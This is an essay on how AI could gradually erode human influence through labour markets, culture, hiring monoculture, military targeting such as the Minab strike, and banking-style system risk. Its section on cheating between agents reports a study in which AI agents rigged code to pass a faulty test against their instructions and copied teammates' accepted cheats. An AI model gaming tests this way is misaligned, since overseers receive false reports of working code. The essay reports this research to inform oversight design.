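Employers also control the count of AI layoffs, because it depends on the reasons they give. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is automating, while one that is replacing people with AI may keep quiet to avoid bad publicity. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that companies attributed about 1,200 layoffs to AI in October 2026. The average since May 2023 is nearly 5,000 a month. AI may have replaced fewer people that October, or companies may have changed their explanation. CFi.CN notes that they now mostly cite markets and the economy.

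The effects may also arrive late. Many people expected a wave of AI layoffs in 2026, and it did not come. Goldman expects another year of little hiring and firing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*), but still thinks AI could displace one worker in 11. Its economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If he is right, AI layoffs will stay low until a recession and then jump, just when their cause is hardest to identify. Sceptics reply that bosses keep people for reasons that have little to do with output, in which case Goldman's displacement forecast may be too high.

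Labour's share of national income is a sounder measure because government statisticians calculate it and no single employer can change it much. In the United States it has stayed near 60% for so long that a lasting fall would be easy to notice. But people would still disagree about whether the fall was bad.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year, of which workers receive 60. AI then doubles output to 200, and workers receive 80. Their share has fallen from 60% to 40%, yet they can buy a third more. A finance minister would probably call this a success, and so might most of the workers. Kulveit and colleagues would see the beginning of relative disempowerment, because workers' spending now directs a smaller part of the economy. A union might object only if some of its members had lost their jobs. All three accept the same figures, so better statistics would not resolve their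 disagreement.

Rising pay would not settle the argument either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages grow early in automation, then collapse before machines can do every task. People who wait for pay to fall before worrying might find that workers have little bargaining power left. But the model is an illustration rather than a forecast, and someone who doubts its assumptions has no reason to give up the extra income now. For work, then, the answer to the first question, whether the parties agree on the problem, is no.

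### Taxes and limits on AI

People disagree about the remedies in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues propose a progressive tax on AI revenue to redistribute income and pay for people to keep taking part in important sectors. Those who accept a falling labour share in exchange for growth would see the tax as penalising growth.

Revenue from AI is also hard to define. An insurer that handles claims with AI earns its money by selling insurance. If software does half the work on a policy, the taxable amount could be half the premium, the wages the insurer saved, or the fee it paid for the software. These would lead to very different tax bills, and the company would argue for the smallest.

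Kulveit and colleagues warn that limits on AI often sacrifice something valuable, and that the more they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get around them. As an invented example, suppose a law required a person to decide every insurance claim, at a cost of $20 each, when software could do it for $1. An insurer with a million claims a year could save $19 million by evading the law, for instance by paying a few people to approve whatever the software proposed. If the law covered only the 10,000 most disputed claims, evasion would save $190,000, and the insurer would probably comply. But that law would keep far fewer people in work, so the limits that are easiest to maintain may be those that preserve the least human influence.

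Countries face the same difficulty. If some give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, though they think these may be important steps towards something more robust.

An incentive to evade a rule does not mean that evasion will succeed. Income tax takes a large part of many people's pay, and most of them still pay it, partly because their employers report their wages to the tax office. Companies that sell AI know what each customer buys, so they could report purchases for an AI tax in the same way. A firm that ran a downloaded model on its own computers would escape this check, but a government could tolerate some evasion. It has much less power over other countries that choose not to tax AI,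 so the warning is more convincing for international competition than for domestic tax evasion.

A smaller piece of the problem of work is the income of people who lose their jobs. A government could offer wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone's next job pays less. A person who used to earn $1,000 a week and now earns $700 might receive half the gap, $150 a week, for two years. The United States used to run a similar scheme for older workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Both wages appear in tax records, so neither the worker nor the employer can easily falsify them. Officials would also know within a year or two whether people were finding comparable work. The scheme would work best if it ignored the cause of the layoff, because otherwise officials would have to rely on companies' explanations.

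Wage insurance would do nothing for people who were never hired. This is a serious gap, because Wilkins reports that early-career technology workers have a higher unemployment rate than their industry's average. It also would not restore workers' influence, since a laid-off worker whose weekly payment covers the rent still cannot strike against a company that no longer needs them.

### Culture

Researchers could also measure some changes in culture, for example by surveying people on whether they use AI as a companion. Kulveit and colleagues observed in 2025 that dedicated AI romantic partners were becoming more common and that a growing number of people described leading models as close friends.

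The survey answers could fit more than one account of the problem. If people with AI companions were lonelier than others, a single survey could not show whether lonely people had turned to AI or AI had taken up time they would have spent with others. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI companions appeal because most people lack easy access to unlimited affection and patience from other people, and a machine can supply something like them at any hour. A teenager with nobody to talk to may be better off with such a companion than with none.

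Counting AI-made content is harder. Someone has to decide how to classify a song whose writer took the melody from a program and wrote the words alone. Audiences cannot always identify AI work. Porter and Machery (2024), cited by Kulveit and colleagues, found that people could not distinguish AI-generated poems from human ones and rated the AI poems more favourably. A count would therefore depend on what creators disclose, and a songwriter who expects listeners to look down on AI has a reason not to disclose using it. Compulsory labels would help if someone checked that they were accurate.

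Even an accurate count of human-made work might mislead, because people could write more songs and novels than ever while having less effect on what most of the world reads, hears and believes. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America today. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach larger audiences, yet their cultures remain marginal within the states where they live.

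The decisive difficulty is authority. Even if researchers agreed that AI made 60% of popular music and that a third of teenagers had an AI companion, somebody would still have to judge whether those numbers were too high, and have the right to lower them. Governments sometimes claim such a right. France, for example, has long required radio stations to play a minimum share of songs in French, but people remain free to listen to anything else at home. A limit on whom or what people may confide in would reach much further into private life.

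Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state deciding which cultural expression is acceptable would gain unprecedented power over how its citizens understand the world. Culture fails at the fifth question because no body has authority over it, and there are good reasons not to give any body that authority. The failure in hiring is different, because New York could give its regulator more power without threatening anyone's freedom of thought.

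Even a single authority could have done little to control the spread of "Sydney", a volatile and occasionally hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some of those models, including ones from other companies, would slip into a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues say that the harm was small, but treat the case as an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily. Labels on AI-made text would have covered the chatbot's own words but not the newspaper articles, which people wrote.

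The safety of companion apps for children is a more manageable piece. A regulator could require the apps to tell children they are talking to a program, refuse romantic role play with them, and direct any child who mentions suicide to help. Inspectors could pose as 13-year-old users and record how often an app failed, so the company would not control the measure. Most parties agree on the aim, consumer regulators already have powers over unsafe products, and a company can correct an app within days. Children who lie about their age would remain a difficulty.

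Such a rule would rightly leave adults alone. It would not settle whether companions are changing what people expect from one another. A teenager may prefer a companion to every classmate even if that companion passes every safety inspection.

### Why states need soldiers and police

A government that wants to use force against its own people has so far had to persuade other people to do it. Soldiers and police can refuse individual orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that they can also overthrow a government, or stand aside while others do, if it treats them badly or does too much harm to the families and towns they come from. In the longer run, states that needed motivated armies had reason to extend political rights to the people who served in them.

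Depending on soldiers has sometimes restrained rulers, but not always. In 1986 the Philippine president Ferdinand Marcos sent troops against rebel officers, but the soldiers would not fire on the crowds blocking their way, and Marcos fled the country. In 1989 a Chinese general refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed, and the troops killed hundreds of people or more. A ruler who depends on soldiers therefore cannot be sure that they will carry out a terrible order.

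By doing the work of soldiers, police and informers, AI could remove the uncertainty about whether they will obey. Nobody can measure how much of this check on power remains, because nobody knows how many soldiers would refuse an order until somebody gives it. The number of soldiers is a poor measure. An army half the size might be just as likely to refuse, while a small force of loyal technicians with many drones might never refuse.

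### Rules on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have worked on a narrower question, whether weapons may choose and attack targets with little or no human control. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to start developing rules. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding. Under the wording reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), governments will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

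The procedure explains much of this result. The talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified, and they decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. In Roberts's terms this is a collaborative strategy, and the countries with the most advanced weapons have the most reason to stop it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a significant achievement but acknowledged that others might see the glass as half empty. Campaigners complained that governments had only agreed to keep talking.

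The countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in the 1990s, after talks under the same convention had failed to produce one. Their 1997 treaty now covers most countries, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. An autonomous weapons treaty without those three might still make the weapons less acceptable, but it would not restrain the armies most likely to use them, and it might not cover police forces.

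A ban would also not cover software that recommends targets while people do the firing. The United States used AI this way in its war with Iran in 2026.

### Who decided in the Iran war

The war began on 28 February 2026 with joint American and Israeli strikes on Iran. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). They used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines hundreds of intelligence sources and recommends targets. Accounts of the role of Anthropic's model Claude differ slightly. The Washington Institute calls it an additional reasoning layer within Maven, while The New York Times (2026) wrote that it did not directly create targets but helped identify points of interest.

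The head of Air Force special operations credited AI with cutting the time needed to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which made crews safer.

On the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, and Iranian state media gave a higher figure. The Pentagon has not published its findings. Cohen writes in the CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that early assessments indicated the US was responsible and that the military had believed the site was a naval base.

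American commanders say that people were in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as DefenseScoop reported. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision to strike the school. However, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) also reports, citing Bloomberg, that Maven had recommended the site. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) quotes critics at a Washington hearing who doubt that people can check targets at the pace of AI targeting.

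Both sides could be right about Minab. CNN's sources said that senior commanders, in their rush to provide targets, bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the target-development platform. If this is accurate, people decided to go ahead despite the software's warnings. But the commanders were also working at a pace that software had made possible. People can make such mistakes without AI, as the crew of the USS *Vincennes* did in 1988 when they shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

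The pace seems to have been a choice. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but seven reviewers on duty around the clock could have spent ten minutes on each, and about 210 could have spent five hours on each. Planners had presumably examined many of the targets before the war. Trained analysts are scarce, but the United States has well over a million people on active duty. Commanders who wanted a careful review of every target could have assigned more people or struck fewer targets.

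Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, thinks people arguing over whether humans or machines should make decisions are missing the biggest risk, which is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". After Minab that check was incomplete. CNN reported that by early July the military had still not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One official said an independent investigation was meant to replace it. Central Command, which ran the war, received the investigator's report in April and kept it. Two dozen Democratic senators have demanded the findings.

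AI-assisted targeting fails the second question because the military whose conduct is in dispute holds nearly all the evidence. It also fails the fourth, since nobody can undo a strike.

### A record of who approved each strike

A record of approvals seems the easiest piece to separate from the larger problem. For each strike, it would name the person who approved it and show how much time they had, what the software recommended, which warnings it displayed and who overrode them. Much of this information probably exists already, since the alerts came from the military's own platform. Commanders who say humans always decide should have little objection in principle. Congress has the authority to require the record, as it showed when it wrote the rules for closing military bases.

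The record would have to go automatically to an inspector outside the chain of command, because the Pentagon's own oversight is weak. Its office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Congress's auditors also found that the department's AI projects do not always follow its own guidelines, as Eisner reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

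Without an outside inspector, the public may learn very little. In 2019 Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed during a raid in Syria, and the commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and badly injured a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven's role became public only in 2026, and the number of strikes it assisted in Iraq and Syria is still secret.

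Since Minab, Central Command has tightened its procedures and used more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Better checks could catch an old satellite image, but they would not have helped if commanders ignored the warnings, as CNN's sources say they did. A record of who dismissed each warning might have helped, because those people would have known that an inspector could ask them why.

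But the record would not preserve the state's need for soldiers, who can refuse to take part. Ten officers could approve 10,000 strikes, each logged with a name and a time, and the inspector would find every entry in order. The state would no longer need the thousands of people who once found the targets, planned the attacks and flew the aircraft.

### Sorting the pieces

In the table, a piece is tameable if a government could get good answers to most of the six questions through ordinary legislation. It is partly tameable if one serious obstacle remains that better enforcement or wider agreement could reduce. Pieces marked "no" are not tameable because people disagree about the aim, nobody can measure what matters, or nobody should have the authority.

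| Piece | Tameable? | Main obstacle | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of people who lose their jobs | Yes | Cost | People never hired; workers' bargaining power |
| Safety of companion apps for children | Yes | Children who lie about their age | Whether people come to prefer machines |
| Tax on AI revenue | Partly | Defining the revenue; countries that do not tax | Who makes economic decisions |
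| Labels on AI-made content | Partly | Creators who do not disclose | Which ideas spread |
| Record of who approved a strike | Partly | The military holds the evidence | How few people a war requires |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | Partly | Any one country can block agreement | Software that only recommends targets |
| Labour's share of income | No | Disagreement over whether a fall is bad | – |
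| Human influence over culture | No | No body has, or perhaps should have, authority | – |
| The state's need for soldiers and police | No | Nobody can measure willingness to refuse | – |

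## What is lost when the parts are treated separately

A government could insure the wages of laid-off workers, inspect companion apps for children and require the military to record who approved each strike. Even if all three programmes succeeded, people could still lose influence, partly because the programmes were separate. Harm can spread from one part of society to another, and a remedy can overburden a part that cannot cope. Decisions that look sound individually can share the same fault, and a local success can make a larger reform harder. Someone evaluating any single programme would probably miss these effects.

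### When a system can be divided

Working on a problem one piece at a time can save a great deal of effort. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief trying combinations at random would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the thief can set them one at a time and needs about 500. A tame piece of a wicked problem resembles a dial that clicks, because people can tell when they have it right. But the method fails if turning one dial changes the correct setting of another.

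Simon, an American social scientist, called a system "nearly decomposable" if interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them. His example was a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

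As the example illustrates, each part of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, the others affect it, but only through some overall quantity, such as a room's average temperature. Someone who checked the thermometers after a few hours might conclude that the rooms did not affect one another. Evaluators who follow a policy for only a year or two could make the same mistake.

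Simon thought most complex systems were nearly decomposable, including organisations, where people deal mainly with their own department, and economies, where a price depends mostly on a few other prices and some broad averages. He made one exception for the economy, which was consumption, because it has strong links to most industries and so can't be treated as a separate part. This exception matters here because household spending is one of the main ways people influence the economy. If AI reduced wages, households could afford less, and the effects would reach nearly every industry.

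He also admitted that people might overlook complex systems that are not built this way, because such systems would be too complicated to understand. Dividing problems may therefore have succeeded partly because of which problems people chose to study.

### Losses that feed one another

Even weak links between domains can determine whether a system recovers. Suppose, as an illustration, that a country has lost some human influence in its economy, culture and state, and that we can measure each loss in points. In every period, each loss shrinks to 0.95 of its size as people adapt, but each domain also takes on a share *c* of the losses in the other two. If the losses are *E*, *C* and *S*, the economy's loss in the next period is 0.95*E* + *c*(*C* + *S*), and the other two follow the same pattern.

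Adding the three equations gives the total loss, which is multiplied by 0.95 + 2*c* each period because each loss spills over into two other domains. If *c* is 0.02, the factor is 0.99 and the country slowly recovers. If *c* is 0.03, the factor is 1.01 and the loss grows without limit. The table starts with a 10-point loss, all in the economy.

| Periods | Total loss, no links | Total loss, *c* = 0.02 | Total loss, *c* = 0.03 | Economy's loss, *c* = 0.03 |
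|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 6.6 |
| 30 | 2.1 | 7.4 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 6.1 | 16.4 | 5.6 |

Each domain looks safe when studied alone, because its own loss shrinks by 5% per period in every column. The last column is more worrying because the economy's loss falls for the first 30 periods while the total loss grows. An economics ministry could therefore report improvement in each of those periods. The economy's loss then starts to rise, because the state and culture have each lost over four points and are passing some of that loss back to it.

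The difference between recovery and runaway loss is one hundredth of a loss per period. No existing indicator of human influence could detect a difference that small, and nobody has measured *c*, so the example can't show which case the world is in. It does show that the whole can fail to recover even if each domain would recover by itself.

Domains do affect one another, but not always for the worse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence of one social system on another neither inherently helps nor harms human interests. States regulate harmful companies, and companies also lobby states. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both laws and public attitudes to smoking. Job losses, by contrast, might provoke strikes and new laws that limit the harm, as Jedlička expects. That would make *c* negative in the example. At −0.01, the total would shrink to 0.93 of its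 size in each period, faster than any domain would recover alone. The disagreement between Jedlička and the gradual disempowerment thesis is largely about the sign of *c*.

The links may also change with the size of the loss. The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) notes that such non-linearity is a problem for near-decomposability. If *c* were 0.02 while the loss was small and 0.03 once it was large, the country would recover from small losses but not from large ones. Pilot projects are small by design, so they would test only losses from which the country recovers.

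### A remedy that moves the burden

A remedy can also work by shifting the problem elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state that taxes AI companies and pays the proceeds to people whose work AI has replaced. The payments would solve the most urgent economic problem. But governments have answered to working people partly because they needed the taxes those people paid. Once the state no longer needed its citizens' earnings and they depended on its payments, economic influence would move from them to the state.

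Suppose, using invented figures, that a government once raised 70% of its revenue from working people, and one household in ten lived mainly on state payments. After automation, it raises 20% from working people, and six households in ten live mainly on payments. The welfare ministry accurately reports that poverty has halved, and the electoral commission accurately reports that the vote was free and turnout was steady. Neither mentions that the government could now cut off payments to a rebellious region without losing much revenue, because neither office is responsible for comparing the revenue figures with the payment figures.

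Oil-funded rentier states are the closest real example. Kulveit and colleagues note that such a state can use its wealth to keep the loyalty of the elite and the army, whose support it needs more than the public's. Norway is a counterexample, since it earns a great deal from oil but remains one of the world's most democratic countries. But it was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. Its history suggests that strong institutions can keep an oil-rich state democratic, at least if people continue to pay taxes.

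Pensioners are another counterexample. In many rich countries they depend on the state, yet politicians are usually afraid to cut their payments because pensioners have votes and are organised. But they also live among workers who pay taxes, expect pensions themselves and would object to cuts in their parents' income. A country in which nearly everyone lived on state payments would have no such group to object on their behalf.

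The amount of dependence therefore matters. Two years of wage insurance for people who have lost their jobs would hardly change how much a government needs its citizens, but a lifelong income for most of the population might. The form of support matters too. If people owned shares in AI companies in their own names, officials could not end that support by stopping a monthly payment. A government that no longer needed its citizens could still confiscate the shares, but it would have to do so openly.

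Moving power in the opposite direction also has a drawback. Kulveit and colleagues observe that giving individuals more democratic control over the state could protect it. But this would leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture, for example if AI-made propaganda persuaded many voters. Any single remedy probably relies on some other part of society, so the practical question is whether that part is strong enough.

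### The same rejection everywhere

Correlation, meaning that decisions tend to go wrong together, is easier to measure than a shifted burden. If five employers each reject 30% of applicants and judge independently, all five will reject about 24 of every 10,000 people who apply to them all (0.3⁵, or 0.24%). If they all use the same model with the same pass mark, that number rises to 3,000. An auditor who checked each employer separately would find the same rejection rate in both cases, and could find identical impact ratios.

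Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue on philosophical and mathematical grounds against worrying about it. They point out that the contrast between 0.24% and 30% assumes fixed pass marks. If the five employers have a fixed number of jobs to fill, they must hire the same number of people whichever software they use. An employer whose favourite candidate has gone to a rival will take the next one on the list.

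They illustrate this with three candidates and two firms that each hire one person. If the firms share a ranking, the third-ranked candidate gets no job, and any given candidate is third in two of the six possible rankings. If each firm has its own ranking, any given candidate is left without a job in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings. The chance is one in three either way. A candidate ranked second by both firms can still get no job if each firm prefers a different person.

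This is a good objection to the claim that monoculture creates unemployment, but a weaker one to the claim that the same people would lose every time. Suppose the firms in the three-person example hire again every year. With a shared ranking that never changed, the third candidate would be out of work every year, whereas with separate rankings that changed from year to year, different candidates would be out of work in different years. In reply to a similar point, Hedden and Raghavan argue that shared software need not be fixed, because firms experiment with it and its output can vary at random.

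They also see an advantage in a shared model, since discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one ranking than in the combined effect of many. They find more merit in the objection that several independent models together have more information than any one of them, and that a single model tends to keep choosing familiar kinds of people instead of finding out how unfamiliar ones would do. Combining many models into one could recover the lost information, but they doubt that this is practical.

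Real hiring data lie between the two extremes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to identify applicants who played like a group of at least 50 current employees. On average, the models did not recommend 42% of applications, which the paper counts as rejections because managers were unlikely to consider them further.

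Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% failed at all four. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, about 3% would have failed at all four. Of those who applied to ten, 4% failed at all ten, compared with about one in 6,000 by the same rough calculation. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 21 people. People who find a job also stop applying, so those who reach ten applications may have been doing badly from the start.

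The researchers got round that problem by rerunning the models. They scored 939 applicants against each of 495 models, and even the least successful person passed 52. But applicants usually look for similar jobs, so the researchers also simulated people who applied only to positions connected to their earlier applications. These people needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. Other researchers had earlier sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, which used a mixture of people and different software. The pattern of rejections there was close to what independent decisions would produce.

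One vendor thus produced a clear excess of repeated rejections, though far below the 30% in the five-employer example. The researchers could not tell whether the people rejected everywhere would have been good at the jobs. If not, some of the agreement between the models was justified.

### Different models that agree

Buying language models from different companies may not help employers much in avoiding the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced agreement a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

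Kim and colleagues then simulated up to 20 firms that filled the same kind of job and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. AI has improved since then, which may have made this worse, because the correlation rose with accuracy.

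Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked at where the agreement comes from. They tested ten models from ten companies, each in a base version trained only to predict text and a finished version trained further to follow instructions. The models chose between two invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age, and counted that candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time.

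The share excluded rose from 5.6% with the base versions to 17.3% with the finished ones. If each model had picked by tossing a coin, the share would have been about 1%. Most of the added agreement seems to have been about qualifications, since the finished models paid more attention to skills and experience. Employers want that, and it supports Hedden and Raghavan's relaxed view. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older applicants. The finished models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones.

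An employer could never notice such a difference in its own 20 or 30 hires a year. Bone and colleagues therefore want a central regulator to measure how strongly different firms' decisions correlate. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies obtain data from vendors, which can follow one applicant across many employers. Both proposals would require linking the records of separate firms, which no existing hiring audit does. Bone and colleagues tested fairly small, publicly downloadable models on short invented candidate profiles, so the exact rates may not carry over to commercial recruitment.

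The important change for human influence is in what an applicant can do after a refusal. An applicant misjudged by one manager can try another, who may judge differently. If a few models screen applicants for all the managers, applying again mostly repeats the same judgment, and an applicant who wants a different result has to get the model changed. Few applicants could even find out which model was used.

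### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

AI systems can also copy each other's behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

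Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work. An automatic label marked code as accepted if it passed every test, including the faulty one. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Both groups had the same models and the same rule against cheating.

Safety-testing these agents one at a time would therefore give misleading results about a team. If each of ten agents cheats 7% of the time, there is about an even chance that at least one cheats in the first round, and if that cheat is accepted into the record, most of the others will probably follow. The chance of a first cheat may be even higher, because agents in teams cheated more than 7% of the time before seeing anyone else's work. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in their instructions saying that code that passed the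 tests would be accepted. Among lone agents who received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then looked at the record cheated, perhaps because a rejected cheat still shows how to do it. The timing of an honest agent's warning about the faulty test mattered more. When the warning came before any label appeared, 20% cheated, but when it came after the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% did.

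Vaid planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These findings may not generalise. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, all the tasks were programming, and most experiments used one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, although another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats readily. The behaviour also faded when the large networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

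Still, the mechanism does not obviously depend on programming. A benefits office might use many agents that learn from a shared file of completed cases. If one agent closed difficult claims without reading the evidence, and the office's software marked those claims as done, the others might treat this as the accepted way to work. This could happen even if each agent had passed its own test before the office installed it. Vaid recommends testing agents together and marking work as accepted only after it passes checks that the agents cannot see.

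### Success that makes change harder

The last kind of loss comes from improving one part successfully. Rittel and Webber argued that an office that computerises its paperwork becomes harder to reorganise. The improved process locks in the existing way of organising the work, so changing it costs more. The people who control the information also gain power, which they may use to block changes to their own jobs. Rittel and Webber intended this as a criticism of reform by small steps.

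Sensible decisions can produce this result. Suppose a city is considering merging its welfare office with its job centre. The merger would cost $4 million in retraining and save $2 million a year, so it would pay for itself in two years. But the city automates the welfare office first, which saves $3 million a year. The merger would now also require $8 million in new software, so it would take six years to pay for itself. A mayor who faces an election in four years will probably drop it.

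The figures are invented. The city saves $3 million a year by automating and gives up $2 million, so automation still leaves it better off. The loss becomes serious if the abandoned reform turns out to be worth much more than expected, or if circumstances change and the city has to reorganise quickly.

Something similar happened in the United States in the spring of 2020, when Congress wanted to replace the pay of people who had lost their jobs in the pandemic. Many states ran unemployment insurance on software several decades old that could not quickly calculate a percentage of each person's previous wage, so Congress settled for a flat supplement of $600 a week. As a result, many low-paid workers received more than they had earned at work. The old systems had paid ordinary claims for years, but their limits restricted the policies Congress could choose in a new situation.

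AI that writes software should make this kind of rigidity less common by letting cities replace programs much more cheaply. It does less about the people who control the information, and it does not restore skills that an office has lost. If caseworkers have stopped deciding cases, a city that wants human judgment back has to hire and train people as well as change the code. Rittel and Webber did not measure how often early successes block later reforms, so nobody knows how large this loss usually is. It may be small in a town that can copy another town's system and large in a country where every office depends on the same one.

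### Sound banks in an unsound system

Bank regulators have already had to learn that checking each bank separately is not enough. From 1988, international rules required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Capital is mainly the owners' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors do. Supervisors checked each bank against the rules and tended to assume that if every bank was sound, the system was too.

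A simple calculation shows why that does not follow. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 8, and all its assets carry the same risk. If it loses 1, it has assets of 99 and capital of 7. To restore its 8% capital ratio, it has to shrink its assets to 87.5, so it sells 11.5, more than a tenth of what it owns. This is prudent for one bank, but if every bank does it at once, prices fall, all of them lose more money, and they have to sell again.

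Before 2008 many banks held similar securities backed by American mortgages, so they lost money at the same time. They had also insured some of these securities with the insurer AIG, which made the banks look safer by moving the risk to AIG. When AIG could not pay, the US government had to lend it $85 billion. In Britain, Northern Rock met its capital requirement, and in 2007 its regulator approved its use of its own risk models. A few months later, in September, the markets it borrowed from stopped lending, and depositors queued in the street to withdraw their money.

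The description "sound banks, unsound system" does not fit some of the banks, which had made reckless loans and would have failed anyway. But the failures spread much further than bad loans alone can explain, and governments changed their approach. Britain, the United States and the European Union each created a body to watch the financial system as a whole. Regulators required the largest banks to hold extra capital because their failure would hurt others. They also introduced a capital buffer that banks build up in good years and may use in bad ones, and began testing all the large banks together against the same imaginary crisis.

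The remedy has worked moderately well. The big banks kept lending when the pandemic struck in 2020, and the Bank of England released its buffer within days. However, governments and central banks also spent enormous sums to support the economy, so nobody knows how the banks would have managed without help. American regulators adopted the same buffer in 2013 but did not raise it above zero in the next ten years, perhaps because it is hard to restrain lending when everything seems to be going well.

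In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day. Congress had relaxed the rules for banks of its size five years earlier because it judged that they did not threaten the financial system. The government nevertheless protected all the bank's depositors to prevent a wider panic. Within days, the Swiss authorities said that Credit Suisse, one of the world's most closely supervised banks, met regulatory requirements, and then arranged its emergency sale to a rival.

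Some of the risk has also moved out of the banks. Investment funds, insurers and other institutions outside the banking rules now hold roughly half of the world's financial assets. In 2022 British pension funds, rather than banks, had to sell government bonds in a hurry, and the Bank of England stepped in to buy them. Supervising the banking system as a whole has made large banks sturdier, but regulators still have to keep widening their view of which institutions belong to the system.

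### Where the comparison with banking fails

The comparison works best for correlation. A regulator could give every hiring vendor the same set of test applicants and count how many fail with every vendor, much as a central bank tests all the big banks against the same hypothetical crisis. It could test teams of AI agents in the same way. The results would be numbers that the vendors or developers could act on.

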